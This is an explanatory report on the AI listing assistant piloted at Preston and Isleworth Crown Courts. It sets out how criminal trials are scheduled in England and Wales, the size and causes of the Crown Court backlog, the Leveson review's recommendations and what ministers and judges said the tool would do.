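# The AI listing assistant for courts in England and Wales announced by David Lammy in February 2026

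## How Crown Court cases get their dates, and how large the backlog is

On 24 February 2026 David Lammy, then Deputy Prime Minister and Justice Secretary, announced an AI tool to help judges and court staff in England and Wales decide when criminal cases come to trial. Press reports, including Computer Weekly's *Deputy prime minister vows to reform justice system with AI*, call it J-AI. In a written statement that day, *Court Modernisation* (UK Parliament, 2026), Lammy told MPs that HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the agency that runs the courts, was developing the tool and that pilots had already begun at Preston and Isleworth Crown Courts.

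Listing means deciding when, where and before which judge a court hears a case. In England and Wales, judges are responsible for it, although much of the work looks clerical. The Crown Court backlog is now more than twice as large as it was before the pandemic.

### Magistrates' courts and the Crown Court

Nearly every criminal case starts in a magistrates' court, where two or three lay magistrates or one district judge deal with less serious offences from start to finish, without a jury. Serious cases go to the Crown Court, where a jury decides guilt and a judge can impose heavier sentences. The Crown Court also sentences some defendants convicted by magistrates and hears appeals against magistrates' decisions. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026), magistrates' courts received about 1.5 million cases in 2025 and the Crown Court received 120,693.

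The type of offence decides which court tries a case. Magistrates try "summary" offences, which include most motoring cases. "Indictable only" offences, such as murder and robbery, must go to the Crown Court. Either court can try offences that are "triable either way", such as theft. A defendant who denies an either-way offence has long been able to insist on a jury, even when the magistrates are willing to keep the case. The government wants to pass a Bill that would end that choice and let the courts decide. The Bill was still before Parliament when Lammy's successor, Alex Norris, set out changes to it in the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026).

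The Crown Court is legally a single court, but it sits at 77 centres, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *New Practice Direction on Listing will support criminal courts to prioritise cases*, and each centre runs its own diary.

### One case, from first hearing to trial

A man who denies burgling a shop, for example, first appears in a magistrates' court. The magistrates send the case to the Crown Court if they think it is too serious for them or if he chooses a jury trial. The most important Crown Court hearing for the court's diary is the plea and trial preparation hearing (PTPH), at which he formally pleads guilty or not guilty.

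Most cases eventually end in a guilty plea, which leaves the court only the sentence to decide. In the last three months of 2025, 61% of defendants who entered a plea had admitted every charge by the time their cases closed, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026). Another 20% had a jury trial after pleading not guilty, and for 18% the prosecution dropped the case. Courts therefore book trial dates for many defendants who will never need them, without knowing for certain which ones those are.

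After a not guilty plea, the judge turns to the trial. Since 1 October 2026, when new national rules called the National Listing Framework took effect, the judge has had to make several listing decisions at or before the plea hearing. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Guidance on Listing Decisions at the PTPH* (2026) covers the case's priority, the length of the trial and the kind of date it will get. A Fixed Date is a particular day on which the court is highly confident of having a judge and a courtroom free. A Flexible Date means the court reasonably expects to hold the trial within a stated period and will give the exact day later.

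The prosecution and defence estimate how many days the trial should take. They must keep this trial estimate realistic and report any material change. The definition of the estimate varies. Under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for Listing Officers and HMCTS Staff* (2026), an estimate should allow for the jury's deliberations. Greater Manchester Crown Courts (2026), in a protocol for local lawyers, count only from the choosing of the jury to when it retires to consider its verdict. In principle, the same trial could be estimated at five days in one court and six or seven in another, which makes it harder to compare estimates with actual trial lengths or to train a computer on them.

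Between the PTPH and the trial, the two sides prepare their cases and certify that they are ready. The court then firms up its plans in stages:

- Four weeks before the trial week, it publishes an Advance List.
- In the following week, staff hold a Case Progression Meeting to check which trials look likely to go ahead.
- Two weeks before the trial week, the court publishes a Firm List.
- On the day before the hearing, it publishes the Daily List, in draft by noon and in final form by 15:30 where practicable.

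A witness in the burglary case might therefore know the date months in advance but not learn which courtroom to go to until the afternoon before.

The Ministry of Justice classifies each listed trial by its outcome. An effective trial goes ahead on its date. In a cracked trial, the case ends that day without a trial, usually because the defendant pleads guilty or the prosecution drops the charges. An ineffective trial is one the court has to postpone, for example because the defendant is absent or the courtroom is already in use. Of the 30,101 Crown Court trials in 2025, 44% were effective, 31% cracked and 25% ineffective, compared with 50%, 34% and 16% in 2019. Around 7,500 trials in 2025 therefore needed a new date after people had already prepared for the original one.

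These percentages leave out vacated trials, which a court removes from the list before the date arrives. The Ministry of Justice counted 5,788 of them in the last quarter of 2025, alongside 7,006 trials that stayed on the list. A vacated trial does less damage than one that collapses on the morning it is due to start, because the court has at least some chance of filling the gap. But many trial dates are cancelled too early to count in the best-known measure of failure.

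### Who decides

Judges, rather than managers or ministers, control when cases are heard. In *A new approach to criminal listing* (2026), the Judiciary of England and Wales calls listing "an integral part of the judicial process" and more than a matter of administrative convenience. One reason is that the date of a trial affects justice. A child's memory of events fades, and a defendant who spends months in custody may be innocent. An earlier date for one case usually means a later one for another, so whoever draws up the list is weighing one person's wait against another's. The other reason is constitutional. The state prosecutes most of these cases, and a minister who controlled listing would have some influence over which judge tried them.

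Lammy accepted in the announcement that "the responsibility for listing sits with the judiciary". Ministers control the courts' funding, and therefore their capacity. The government funds court time in sitting days, each of which is one judge hearing cases in one courtroom for one day. If it caps the number, some courtrooms stand empty however well cases are scheduled. In the same parliamentary statement, Lammy promised to remove the cap for 2026/27 and beyond, although the supply of judges, lawyers and usable courtrooms still limits capacity.

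The Resident Judge at each Crown Court centre is responsible for listing cases. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *National Listing Framework (Guidance No. 3)* places that judge under the supervision of the Presiding Judges, who oversee a region or "circuit", and of the Senior Presiding Judge above them.

The listing officer, an HMCTS employee who acts under the Resident Judge's direction, works on the diary every day. The *Criminal Practice Directions* (2015) already divided the work this way before the new rules. Listing officers do not decide how much priority a case deserves, and they may not shorten an estimate that a judge has confirmed just to make it fit a gap. Only a judge may move one trial to make room for a more urgent one. Listing officers can agree a new date when both sides consent, within limits set by the Resident Judge. If a judge's decision is missing or unclear, the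 Judiciary of England and Wales instructs them to ask rather than guess.

Listing is still hard within those limits. The listing officer has to match each trial with a judge whom the senior judiciary has authorised for that kind of case, and with a room that has the right security and video equipment. Interpreters and intermediaries (specialists who help vulnerable people to follow questions and answer them) must be free on the same days. The officer also has to watch the custody time limit, the legal maximum for holding an unconvicted defendant before trial. The officer does not decide whether each side's case is ready, but is expected to spot practical risks in the readiness information and refer them to a judge where necessary. The trial estimate is one of many factors, but Lammy's written statement singled it out, describing the aim as better information for listing officers about how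 long cases are likely to take.

HMCTS, an agency of the Ministry of Justice, employs the listing officers and runs the court buildings and computer systems. It is now developing software for listing, although listing decisions belong to judges.

### The size of the backlog

The queue is usually measured by the open caseload, which is all the cases a court has received but not yet completed. Ministers and newspapers call this the backlog, which is slightly misleading because it includes cases that arrived last week and are on schedule. Even a court with no delays would have open cases, so the important measures are whether the caseload is growing and how long people's cases stay open.

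It grows when more cases arrive than the court completes. The figures below are from the Ministry of Justice.

| Period | Cases received | Cases completed | Open at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 112,020 | 120,135 | 43,170 |
| 2018 | 98,130 | 103,618 | 33,188 |
| 2019 | 102,487 | 97,373 | 38,341 |
| 2020 | 95,549 | 76,572 | 57,378 |
| 2022 | 94,798 | 90,124 | 63,142 |
| 2023 | 107,417 | 102,149 | 67,599 |
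| 2024 | 121,659 | 114,237 | 74,472 |
| 2025 | 120,693 | 114,490 | 80,462 |
| April to June 2026 | 28,234 | 27,837 | 80,829 |

The pandemic explains much of the backlog, but not all of it. The caseload was already rising in 2019, according to the National Audit Office's *Reducing the backlog in the Crown Court* (2024). Court closures in 2020 added about 19,000 cases that year. The total has risen by about 23,000 more since the end of 2020, with the courts open. In 2025 the Crown Court received about 8% more cases than in 2016 but completed fewer.

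In 2025 the Crown Court completed some 6,200 fewer cases than it received, so completing about 5% more would have kept the backlog level. A modest efficiency gain from better scheduling might therefore stop the backlog growing, if the number of new cases stayed the same. Reducing the backlog from 80,000 back to 38,000 would take a far larger gain.

When Lammy spoke in February 2026, the latest official total was 79,619 open cases at the end of September 2025. The figure came from the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2025), published in December, and Senedd Research's *The Crown Court backlog* (2026) also reported it. The total in the next bulletin, published in March, was above 80,000.

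Small differences between published totals mean little, because the Ministry revises its counts. It first gave 80,203 cases for 31 December 2025 and later 80,462. Between those two publications, the Bar Council, the barristers' professional body, quoted 80,098 for that date and 80,061 for the end of March 2026 in *New court stats cast serious doubts over plans to cut jury trials*. The apparent fall of 37 cases is much smaller than the revisions.

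The latest backlog figure is 80,829 cases at 30 June 2026, which the Ministry published on 24 September. The next is due on 10 December. On the revised series, the backlog grew by fewer than 400 cases in the first half of 2026, compared with roughly 6,000 in the whole of 2025. At least part of the slowdown came from fewer new cases. From April to June the Crown Court received nearly 2,000 fewer cases than in an average quarter of 2025, and it completed slightly fewer.

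The backlog differs widely by region. The Ministry of Justice reported that London had 19,339 open cases at the end of 2025, 21% more than a year earlier, while the North West was the only region where the number fell, by 2%. The two pilot courts, Isleworth in London and Preston in the North West, may well have started from quite different local trends, and any before-and-after comparison would have to allow for that.

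Half of all open Crown Court cases at the end of 2025 were more than 188 days old, compared with 90 days in 2019. Defendants who pleaded not guilty and had a jury trial waited a median of 48.9 weeks from the case reaching the Crown Court to the start of the main hearing, up from 27.1 weeks in late 2019. That median covers only finished cases, so it leaves out people still in the queue, some of whom will wait longer. On a web page arguing for its reforms, the Ministry of Justice puts the average wait for rape victims at 423 days and counts 6,000 cases that have been open for more than two years. The ministry also projects a backlog of over 200,000 cases by 2035 if nothing changes.

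The number of cases open for a year or more has risen faster than the total. It reached 21,002 at the end of 2025, up 27% in twelve months, and a record 22,124 at the end of March 2026, according to Solicitor News' *Court delays persist despite rise in crown court disposals, new statistics reveal*. Their share of all open cases is less certain. The Ministry of Justice gave the December number as 28%, which implies a base of about 75,000; on the full total of 80,203 it would be 26%. In October the Ministry wrote that "almost a third" of nearly 81,000 cases had been waiting for a year or longer. A third would be close to 27,000 cases, nearly 5,000 more than in March. The Ministry probably used the smaller base again and rounded up generously, so the true share is probably somewhat under 30%.

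## How failed and badly timed listings lengthen the queue

The backlog should grow by the number of cases the Crown Court receives minus the number it completes. On that basis, it should have grown by 397 cases from April to June 2026 and by 6,203 in 2025.

The subtraction gives a slightly different result from the official figure, because the Ministry of Justice counts the open cases on the last day of each period instead of calculating them from the other two figures. Its count rose by 5,990 in 2025, which is 213 less than the subtraction gives. The two methods have agreed to within about 800 cases in every year since 2017, so the subtraction is accurate enough to use here.

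Listing affects the backlog mainly through the number of cases completed, because the number arriving depends on the police, prosecutors and magistrates' courts. A case can be completed without a trial, through a guilty plea or a dropped prosecution. A cracked trial therefore still ends its case, or nearly does, but the court loses the time it had set aside. An ineffective trial leaves the case unfinished, so it has to be listed again, which takes up a second slot in the court's diary.

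### How a trial date fails

If a court has kept Monday to Friday free for the burglary trial and the defendant pleads guilty on Monday morning, the courtroom has no trial by lunchtime. To fill the gap, the listing officer needs another case that can finish by Friday, with the defendant, two prepared barristers and all the witnesses available.

When a trial overruns, it disrupts the next case. If a five-day trial lasts seven days, it takes up the following Monday and Tuesday. The next five-day trial then has only three days before the one after it is due to start, so the court must either delay all the later trials or postpone one of them. A two-day overrun can therefore make another case lose its five-day slot, and the three remaining days may go unused unless a short trial is ready.

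Courts know that many trials will collapse, so they often list more than they have room for. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge, reviewed this practice in the *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (the Leveson review), which he carried out for the government and published in two parts, in July 2025 and February 2026. He writes in the overview volume that over-listing is meant to keep a court occupied when a case ends sooner than expected. If fewer trials collapse than the listing officer allowed for, the court has to send the extra trials away.

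Leveson concludes that over-listing leads to ineffective trials and wasted resources in all courts. It clearly wastes the time of witnesses who took a day off work and barristers who prepared for trials that did not go ahead. Its effect on the number of cases completed is harder to judge, because when a court turns a trial away for lack of a room, the room is being used for another trial. A court that never over-listed would have fewer ineffective trials but more empty courtrooms, and it might well complete fewer cases.

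Other trials are not ready when their date arrives. The prosecution may still be waiting for a forensic report, or may not have finished disclosure, its duty to hand over material that could help the defence. Part 1 of the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts (2025) attributes some late and incomplete disclosure to inexperienced police officers and a national shortage of detectives. It also reports that the average gap between the plea hearing and the listed trial date grew from 384 days in May 2022 to 495 days in October 2024, based on internal HMCTS data with serious quality problems. Even so, sixteen months ought to be enough to prepare most cases. Short-staffed teams and work left until the date is near probably cause more unready trials than dates set too early.

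### Rates and recorded reasons

From April to June 2026 the Crown Court listed 7,766 trials. According to the Ministry of Justice, 44% were effective, 31% cracked and 25% ineffective, the same split as in all of 2025. The share of effective trials has stayed at 44% since 2023. The ineffective rate peaked at 36% in 2022, when criminal barristers went on strike over fees, and has not returned to the 14% to 16% that was normal before the pandemic.

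The number of trials has also fallen. In 2016 the Crown Court listed 37,340 trials, of which about 19,000 went ahead on the day. In 2025 it listed 30,101, of which about 13,200 went ahead. Ineffective trials rose over the same period, from about 5,600 to about 7,500.

The number of vacated trials rose every quarter from the spring of 2023 to a record at the end of 2025. In that last quarter, vacated trials and those that stayed in the list added up to about 12,800 trial dates, of which roughly 2,900, or 23%, produced a trial as planned. Many of the rest ended in guilty pleas and needed no trial. Even so, a listing officer who schedules a trial will more likely than not have to change the entry.

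The Ministry of Justice publishes the reasons courts record for these failures, though it added those for vacated trials only in March 2026. The table lists the most common reasons for October to December 2025. The trial numbers are calculated from the percentages, and the last column is a judgement about what scheduling could do.

| Recorded reason | Share of its group | Trials (approx.) | Could better scheduling help? |
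|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective: over-listing | 26% | 470 | Yes, though some of it reflects a plain shortage of court time |
| Ineffective: defendant absent | 11% | 200 | Hardly |
| Ineffective: prosecution not ready | 10% | 180 | A little, if someone spots the problem early enough to reuse the slot |
| Vacated: defendant changed plea to guilty | 33% | 1,910 | It cannot prevent these, but it can refill the slot |
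| Vacated: prosecution dropped the case | 19% | 1,100 | As above |
| Vacated: court time expected to run out | 14% | 810 | Partly |

Over-listing and an expected lack of court time together account for about 1,280 trial dates in the quarter, or one in ten. These are the failures that better scheduling could most directly reduce, but it could not eliminate them, because a court with more trials than its judges can hear will run out of time however it arranges the list.

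More than half of the ineffective trials fall into categories that each account for no more than 10% of the total. Better scheduling cannot prevent some of these failures, such as a frightened witness not coming to court. If a barrister is missing because of another trial in a different city that morning, a system with access to both diaries might have avoided the clash, but scheduling cannot help if no barrister will take the case.

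Late prisoner deliveries are mostly a transport problem. The Leveson review found that remand prisoners (those in custody awaiting trial) are increasingly held in prisons other than the one that normally serves their court, so vans travel further and arrive late. Better scheduling could help slightly. Leveson recommends giving escort contractors better information about court lists, along with live data on where each prisoner is.

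The records also contain little information about overruns. In the magistrates' courts, other cases running over caused 10% of ineffective trials in late 2025. In the Crown Court, overruns are not among the top three reasons, but a trial displaced by one might easily be recorded as over-listed, since both look the same to the people waiting outside the courtroom. Jury trials vary so much in length that overruns are likely. In jury trials where the defendant denied fraud, the median hearing time was 18.4 hours and the mean was 58.1. A few very long trials raise the mean, and one of them can disrupt a courtroom's schedule for months.

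### Courtroom days lost in a year: an example

Official effectiveness rates count trials, so they don't measure how many days courtrooms stand idle. A hypothetical courtroom that sits 200 days a year and hears only trials, each booked for five days, would have 40 trials a year. In this example, 12 of them (30%) collapse on the first morning, and dealing with each collapse uses up that day.

With no other cases to put in their place, the court loses the other four days each time, which adds up to 48 days, or nearly a quarter of the year.

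If half of the collapses have a three-day substitute trial ready to start the next morning, the six substitutes use 18 of the 48 days and the loss falls to 30. With a substitute for every collapse, the court would still lose 12 days, because a three-day trial leaves one day of each four-day gap empty. In general, the number of days lost is N × (4 − 3s), where N is the number of collapses and s is the share that have a substitute.

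| Trials collapsing on the day | No substitute | Substitute half the time | Substitute every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (8 trials) | 32 days | 20 days | 8 days |
| 30% (12 trials) | 48 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| 40% (16 trials) | 64 days | 40 days | 16 days |

At a 30% collapse rate, moving from the first column to the second gives the courtroom six more trials a year, on top of the 28 that go ahead as planned. Cutting the collapse rate from 30% to 20% without any substitutes saves 16 days, almost as much. Earlier notice would save more than either change, because if the court learned of all 12 collapses a few weeks ahead, it could give each trial's full five days to other cases.

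Real courts already do better than the first column, because they over-list partly to have substitutes, and a judge whose trial has collapsed can use the time for sentencing or other short hearings. But the 30% assumption is optimistic. It is close to the official share of cracked trials alone, and a courtroom also empties when a trial fails because the defendant is missing. The example also ignores the burden on each substitute's witnesses and lawyers, who must stand by for a trial that may not start.

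The 18 days saved in the table's example are 9% of that courtroom's year, which is more than the roughly 5% by which completions fell short in 2025. The Crown Court completed about one case for each of the 110,000 sitting days that the government funded for 2025/26, so making up the shortfall would have taken roughly 6,000 extra days. Better use of existing days could therefore plausibly hold the backlog steady, provided that real courts are now losing a similar share of their time to the imaginary one.

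### Late pleas and tired witnesses

A distant trial date can discourage guilty defendants from pleading early. A defendant can get a third off the sentence by pleading guilty at the first opportunity, but only a tenth by pleading on the first day of the trial. Even so, guilty defendants whose trials are two years away have a reason to wait, especially if they are on bail, because punishment is a long way off and the case may collapse in the meantime. Leveson writes that some defendants delay in the hope that victims and witnesses will withdraw.

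When a defendant pleads guilty late, the court has already kept days free for a trial that will not happen, and the police, lawyers and court staff have prepared for it. Other cases wait longer as a result, which gives the defendants in those cases more reason to delay their own pleas. The Leveson review calls this a "positive feedback loop" and expects it to be an important cause of further growth in the backlog.

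The main evidence is the timing of pleas. Among defendants who pleaded guilty to every charge, the share who did so at their fourth hearing or later rose from 12% in 2019 to 22% in 2024. A ten-point rise would mean nearly 1,200 more late pleas among the 11,614 defendants whom the Crown Court dealt with after guilty pleas in the last quarter of 2025. The share of all defendants who pleaded guilty hardly changed, at 64% in 2016 and 61% in 2024, so defendants seem so far to be pleading guilty later rather than not pleading guilty.

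That fits the feedback explanation, but it does not show how much of the change delay has caused. The review notes that serious offences make up a growing share of the backlog and that defendants accused of them are less likely to plead guilty. The measure also counts hearings rather than months, so when a court postpones a trial, the case gains a hearing, and a plea that would have come at the third hearing comes at the fourth. Some of the rise may therefore result directly from ineffective trials, without any change in how defendants think.

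Lawyers may also contribute. Defence practitioners gave the review anecdotal evidence that some colleagues advise clients to hold off pleading guilty in case the trial collapses. Leveson thinks legal aid fees encourage defence lawyers to concentrate on a case late in the process.

Another reason for caution about pleas is that, in research the review cites, the chance of conviction mattered more to defendants than the size of the discount. Leveson still proposed raising the maximum discount to 40%, but this finding suggests that a larger discount would have diminishing returns. It also suggests that delay may affect pleas mainly by weakening the evidence. If witnesses forget or give up, conviction becomes less likely, so a defendant has good reason to wait.

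For defendants in custody, delay can instead encourage guilty pleas. Adrian Usher, the Prisons and Probation Ombudsman, told the Guardian that some people held for four years or more were considering pleading guilty because they expected to be released the same day. Some of them may be innocent, but a court would record their pleas as completed cases like any other.

The review cites a March 2025 report in which Baroness Newlove, then the Victims' Commissioner, described victims whose trials had been postponed seven times or more, and others who could no longer remember the details they would have to give in court. It also cites a BBC report about a defendant charged at 17 whose trial had been rescheduled six times in seven years. These are individual cases, and the review describes the evidence on when and why victims withdraw as "limited and complex".

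The national figures are consistent with them. According to the Ministry of Justice, prosecutors dropped the cases of 10% of defendants before the pandemic and 18% in late 2025. The bulletin does not separate cases in which a witness gave up from those in which the evidence had always been weak, so how much of the increase is due to delay is unknown. The dropped cases also show that the backlog is a flawed measure of success, because when a victim withdraws and the prosecution stops, the case counts as completed and the backlog falls.

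Long waits for trial also cause further delay through their effects on prisons and the legal profession. The Leveson review reports that the remand population almost doubled between December 2018 and December 2024, from about 8,800 to about 17,000. Long waits helped to fill the prisons, and full prisons mean that defendants are held further from their courts. When the vans bringing them arrive late, courts lose hearing time and the waits grow longer.

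In a 2025 survey by the Criminal Bar Association, which represents criminal barristers, a third of the 1,717 respondents were actively trying to leave. Trials that did not go ahead on their scheduled dates were one of the main sources of stress. When barristers leave for that reason, later trials become a little more likely to miss their dates too.

These loops mean that better scheduling could be worth more than the courtroom days it saves directly, because shorter waits would bring earlier pleas and fewer witnesses would drop out. They also make the benefit very hard to forecast. Ministry of Justice projections from March 2025 put the backlog at about 105,000 cases by March 2029 if courts kept working as they had in 2024, but did not account for the risk that delay would reduce guilty pleas. Growth has so far been slower than the projections implied. According to figures quoted by the Bar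 Council, the backlog rose by about 3,700 cases in the year to March 2026, whereas steady growth to 105,000 would have required about 7,200.

### Judges, lawyers and courtrooms

Poor scheduling did not create most of the backlog. Leveson names chronic underfunding as the most significant cause, followed by the growing complexity of criminal cases. The Ministry of Justice's day-to-day budget for 2025/26 was 14% lower in real terms than in 2007/08.

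The cuts reduced the Crown Court's allocated sitting days from about 109,000 in 2015/16 to about 82,000 in 2019/20, according to the Leveson review. The government had an argument for this, since new cases had dropped from around 150,000 in 2010 to 102,000 in 2019. But case numbers began to rise again in 2019, and sitting days were slow to increase. The review suggests, with hindsight, that the courts could have used their spare capacity in the 2010s to clear more of the waiting cases.

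By 2025/26 the allocation was back to 110,000 days, yet the court completed about 5% fewer cases in 2025 than in 2016. Trials now take longer. Jury trials for the most serious offences averaged around 11 hours of hearing time in 2001 and more than 22 in 2024. Leveson attributes this to extra legal safeguards, which he regards as valuable, and to the large amount of phone and other digital evidence that lawyers must analyse and present. Violent and sexual offences also make up more of the caseload. An accurate forecast of trial length would help a court plan around these trials but would not shorten them.

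The tightest constraint is a shortage of lawyers and court staff. The number of duty solicitors, who advise suspects at police stations and magistrates' courts, fell by about a quarter between 2017 and 2024. The number of publicly funded criminal barristers recovered after an earlier dip, but the share with between eight and 22 years' experience dropped from 44% to 31% in six years. Half of the Crown Prosecution Service's courtroom advocates are over 50. HMCTS had 21% fewer staff in 2023/24 than in 2010/11. Court buildings also need £1.3 billion of repairs, and their condition has left some courts unusable.

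The review's team modelled up to 20,000 extra sitting days a year. Leveson recommended building up to a total of 130,000 a year when possible, but accepted that this was out of reach even in the medium term. As a rough estimate, 20,000 more days would complete nearly 21,000 more cases a year at the 2025 rate of about one per sitting day. If new cases stayed at the 2025 level, the backlog would shrink by more than 14,000 a year and return to its 2019 size in about three years. Progress would probably be slower, because the extra days would go largely to trials, which take more court time than guilty pleas.

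Enough court time could, in theory, clear the backlog. But Leveson told MPs in November 2025 that more sitting days would not reduce it on their own, because too often no barrister or prosecutor was available, according to the New Law Journal's *Leveson gives evidence on criminal court reform* (2025). In the overview, Leveson writes that "more money and efficiency measures alone will not be sufficient", and that the courts also need structural reform, chiefly fewer jury trials. Leveson did not guarantee that even the whole package would succeed.

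Three weeks before announcing the listing tool, Lammy likewise told Parliament in a written statement, also titled *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts*, that improving efficiency alone was "not a silver bullet" (Lammy, 2026).

Many barristers reject Leveson's recommendations on juries. The Criminal Bar Association (2026) argues that the backlog would fall if the Crown Court sat at its maximum capacity, defendants had stronger incentives to plead guilty, and "blitz courts" dealt with batches of similar cases in concentrated periods. Leveson's review also recommends more sitting days and earlier pleas, but he and the association disagree about whether these measures would be enough. In October 2026 the government dropped its plan for more judge-only trials, except in complex fraud and financial cases, so more of the reduction now has to come from capacity and efficiency than Leveson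 intended.

The government has removed the cap on Crown Court sitting days for 2026/27 to increase capacity. In principle, this also makes good scheduling more valuable. A court that uses its days efficiently can now keep listing cases for as long as it has the people and rooms, while under the cap it could still run out of funded days.

From April to June 2026, the first quarter without the cap, the Crown Court listed about 3% more trials than in an average quarter of 2025 but completed about 3% fewer cases. One quarter is too short to judge by, because courts need time to recruit judges and book lawyers, and a trial that starts in June may not count as a completed case until much later. Still, one would expect figures like these if funding were no longer the only bottleneck.

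Practitioners doubt that new listing methods can overcome the courts' other constraints. Pump Court's *Making trials run on time* (2026), an article from a barristers' chambers, describes lawyers at plea hearings waiting to hear whether their trial will be in 2029 or 2030. It welcomes parts of the National Listing Framework, such as the rule that if a trial with a Flexible Date is not reached for lack of court time, it should normally get a Fixed Date next. But it points out that the new rules create no courtrooms, judges or advocates, and that complying with them will take time from people who are already overstretched.

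Money also remains a constraint on the efficiency programme. On 3 December 2026 the National Audit Office's *Ministry of Justice 2025-26* reported that the ministry was carrying out many of Leveson's efficiency recommendations, but some would have to wait for the next spending review. It listed demand exceeding capacity in the courts, prisons, probation and legal aid among the ministry's principal risks.

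## Where the tool came from and what ministers said it would do

The listing tool is part of that efficiency programme. Ministers presented it as a response to the Leveson review, but the Ministry of Justice had promised to look into AI for court scheduling six months before Leveson's efficiency recommendations came out.

### A promise to explore, July 2025

The Ministry of Justice's *AI action plan for justice* covers courts, tribunals, prisons and probation. Several projects in the plan already existed in some form. According to Legal Futures' *From dispute resolution to listing*, the ministry had by then tried out AI transcription in the immigration tribunal and software that reads paper forms. For listing, the ministry promised only to explore how AI could improve scheduling. It wrote that AI could "quickly create the best schedules" from live data on staff, capacity, risks and priorities,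 and revise them after a cancellation. It gave the example of the NHS, which it said already used the technology to schedule surgical teams.

Crown Court trials may not have been the main use officials had in mind. The Ministry of Justice's web page on the scheduling work, *AI Scheduling & Resource Management*, puts prison capacity first and includes court listing among "other scheduling challenges". It also contrasts today's manual scheduling with "automatic optimal scheduling". Ministers had to describe the listing tool more modestly when they announced it, because software that drew up a Crown Court list by itself would be making decisions that belong to judges.

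The Ministry of Justice takes the plan's projects through stages called Scan, Pilot and Scale. The scheduling project started in Scan with a 12-week discovery phase, the British government's usual term for researching a problem before building software to solve it. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* (2026), an online progress report, says HMCTS found opportunities to make better use of hearing rooms and to help judges list cases more efficiently. It gives no figures for this finding, so it is unclear how many courts HMCTS studied or how much time it expected to save. HMCTS also consulted listing officers and judges about their practices and constraints. That was sensible, since some of what an experienced listing officer knows, such as whose estimates are usually too short, is probably not in any database.

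The Explorer gives no dates for the discovery phase either. It covers the plan's first year, from 30 July 2025, and the pilots had begun by 24 February 2026, so the research most likely took place between those dates. If it did, HMCTS had at most about 18 weeks after it to build something and install it in two courts. That is quick for a government computer project, which suggests that HMCTS adapted existing technology or started with a fairly simple version.

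### What Leveson recommended, February 2026

Three recommendations in Part 2 of the Leveson review directly concern the tool. In Recommendation 92, Leveson asked the senior judges to write a national listing framework, and he wanted its rules to be "readily capable of being turned into a digital listing tool", according to the text reproduced in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026).

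In his written statement to the UK Parliament, Lammy summarised recommendations 94 and 95 together as proposals to use new technology, particularly AI, to improve scheduling. In the overview volume, Leveson does not number the listing proposals but describes the intended system in more detail. AI tools would "assist this judicial function", and courts would have real-time data dashboards and scheduling tools within Common Platform, the digital case management system for the criminal courts. LexisNexis' *AI, Remote Hearings and Case Management* (2026), a summary for lawyers, adds that the scheduling tool would be national and would bring all listing data together. It also notes that Leveson described types of technology and what they should be able to do, but avoided naming specific platforms.

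Leveson was therefore asking for more than a forecasting aid. A national system inside Common Platform could show a listing officer in Preston which courtrooms were free in Manchester, and would support another of Leveson's proposals, that courts transfer cases to one another more readily. Lammy did not mention Common Platform when announcing the listing tool, so it is unclear whether the tool takes its data from there automatically. If staff have to copy case details between systems, the retyping will use up some of the time the tool saves. Leveson complains about such "rekeying" elsewhere in the overview.

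The judges' formal response, published in July 2026, covers recommendation 92 but not 94 or 95. This fits their stated policy of commenting only on matters within the Lady Chief Justice's responsibilities. It also reflects roughly how the work is split, with judges writing the rules and the government providing the software. However, the Judiciary of England and Wales said it was working with HMCTS "on its development of listing tools".

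Part 2 appeared on 4 February 2026, 20 days before Lammy told Parliament that the pilots had begun. HMCTS could hardly have designed, built and installed the tool in that time. Recommendations 94 and 95 mostly endorsed work already under way, though ministers may well have known what Leveson would say.

### The announcement

Lammy announced the tool at Microsoft's AI Tour at the Excel Centre in London. The ministry issued a press release on the speech, and the written statement went to Parliament on the same day.

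In his speech *We are calling time on the justice system of the past*, Lammy promised to pilot "a new AI listing assistant for judges", which he called J-AI. He said it would process all the information and data available to the judiciary, flag cases that may need action from the court, estimate how much time each case needs, and identify opportunities to list additional cases. The name J-AI does not appear in the press release or the written statement, and Lammy did not explain the J, which presumably stands for "justice" or "judge".

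Lammy gave no example of the tool at work. For the burglary trial described earlier, the lawyers might estimate five days, and the tool might predict closer to seven after comparing the case with past burglary trials. Two months before the trial, it might flag that a forensic report was overdue, so a judge could press the prosecution for it. If another trial in the building finished three days early, it might suggest a short trial to fill the gap.

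These tasks need different data and methods. Forecasting trial length requires records of many past cases. Spotting an overdue report may need only a rule that compares its deadline with today's date, rather than AI. Finding an opening for another case requires data on which judges, rooms and people are free. A tool could do one of these tasks well and the others badly, so accurate forecasts would not show that it can fill gaps in a list.

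In his written statement to Parliament, Lammy mentioned only the forecast, which was meant for listing officers. The Ministry of Justice's press release, *Deputy Prime Minister sets out vision for the justice system* (2026), is even vaguer, promising an "AI-assisted listing assistant" that will make it easier to list cases without saying how.

The Law Gazette reported two other descriptions of the tool, or tools like it, from speeches at a conference of the Criminal Courts Improvement Group, a body led by senior judges that brings the criminal justice agencies together. Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, had tried the tool and called it "seriously exciting". Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice and head of the judiciary in England and Wales, hoped that combining judges' expertise with courtroom data could help predict which trials would run over or under their planned length and which might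 be ineffective. "In the longer term", she said, new tools could also identify cases that should have priority for listing.

| What the tool would do | Who said so |
|---|---|
| Estimate how long cases will take | Lammy, in the speech and the written statement |
| Flag cases that may need court action | Lammy, in the speech only |
| Find opportunities to list additional cases | Lammy, in the speech only |
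| Make listing easier, with digital scheduling instead of paper | Ministry of Justice, in the press release |
| Help to predict overruns, early finishes and ineffective trials | Baroness Carr, in the Law Gazette |
| Identify cases with priority for listing, in the longer term | Baroness Carr, in the Law Gazette |
| Make better use of courtrooms | Ministry of Justice, in the Explorer |

Only the estimate of trial length is mentioned repeatedly, so it is the safest guess at what the first version does. The last item on Baroness Carr's list, picking out urgent cases, is the most sensitive because it comes much closer to the judge's own decision than predicting that a trial will last seven days. She presented it as a possibility for later and said in the same speech that listing decisions "will remain a judicial function".

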